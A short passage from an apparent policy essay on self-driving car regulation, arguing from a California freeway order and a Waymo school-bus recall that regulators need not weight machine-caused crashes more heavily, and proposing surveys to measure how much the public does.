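Neither California's freeway order nor Waymo's school-bus recall shows that regulators use such a weight, even though the order followed construction-zone incidents in which nobody was hurt, and Waymo decided on the recall after reviewing how often human drivers pass buses illegally. In both cases, the alternative to a car with a known fault was the same car repaired or kept off the freeway, not a human driver. Someone who gave all crashes equal weight could therefore have made both decisions.

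Surveys could measure how much weight people give to crashes caused by machines relative to those caused by human drivers. Asking people to choose between a city with 100 serious crashes caused by human drivers and one with 60 caused by machines, and varying the second number, would measure this more directly than asking how safe a machine should be. Elected officials would still have to decide whether the city should adopt the public's weight, preferably before they see the forecast.
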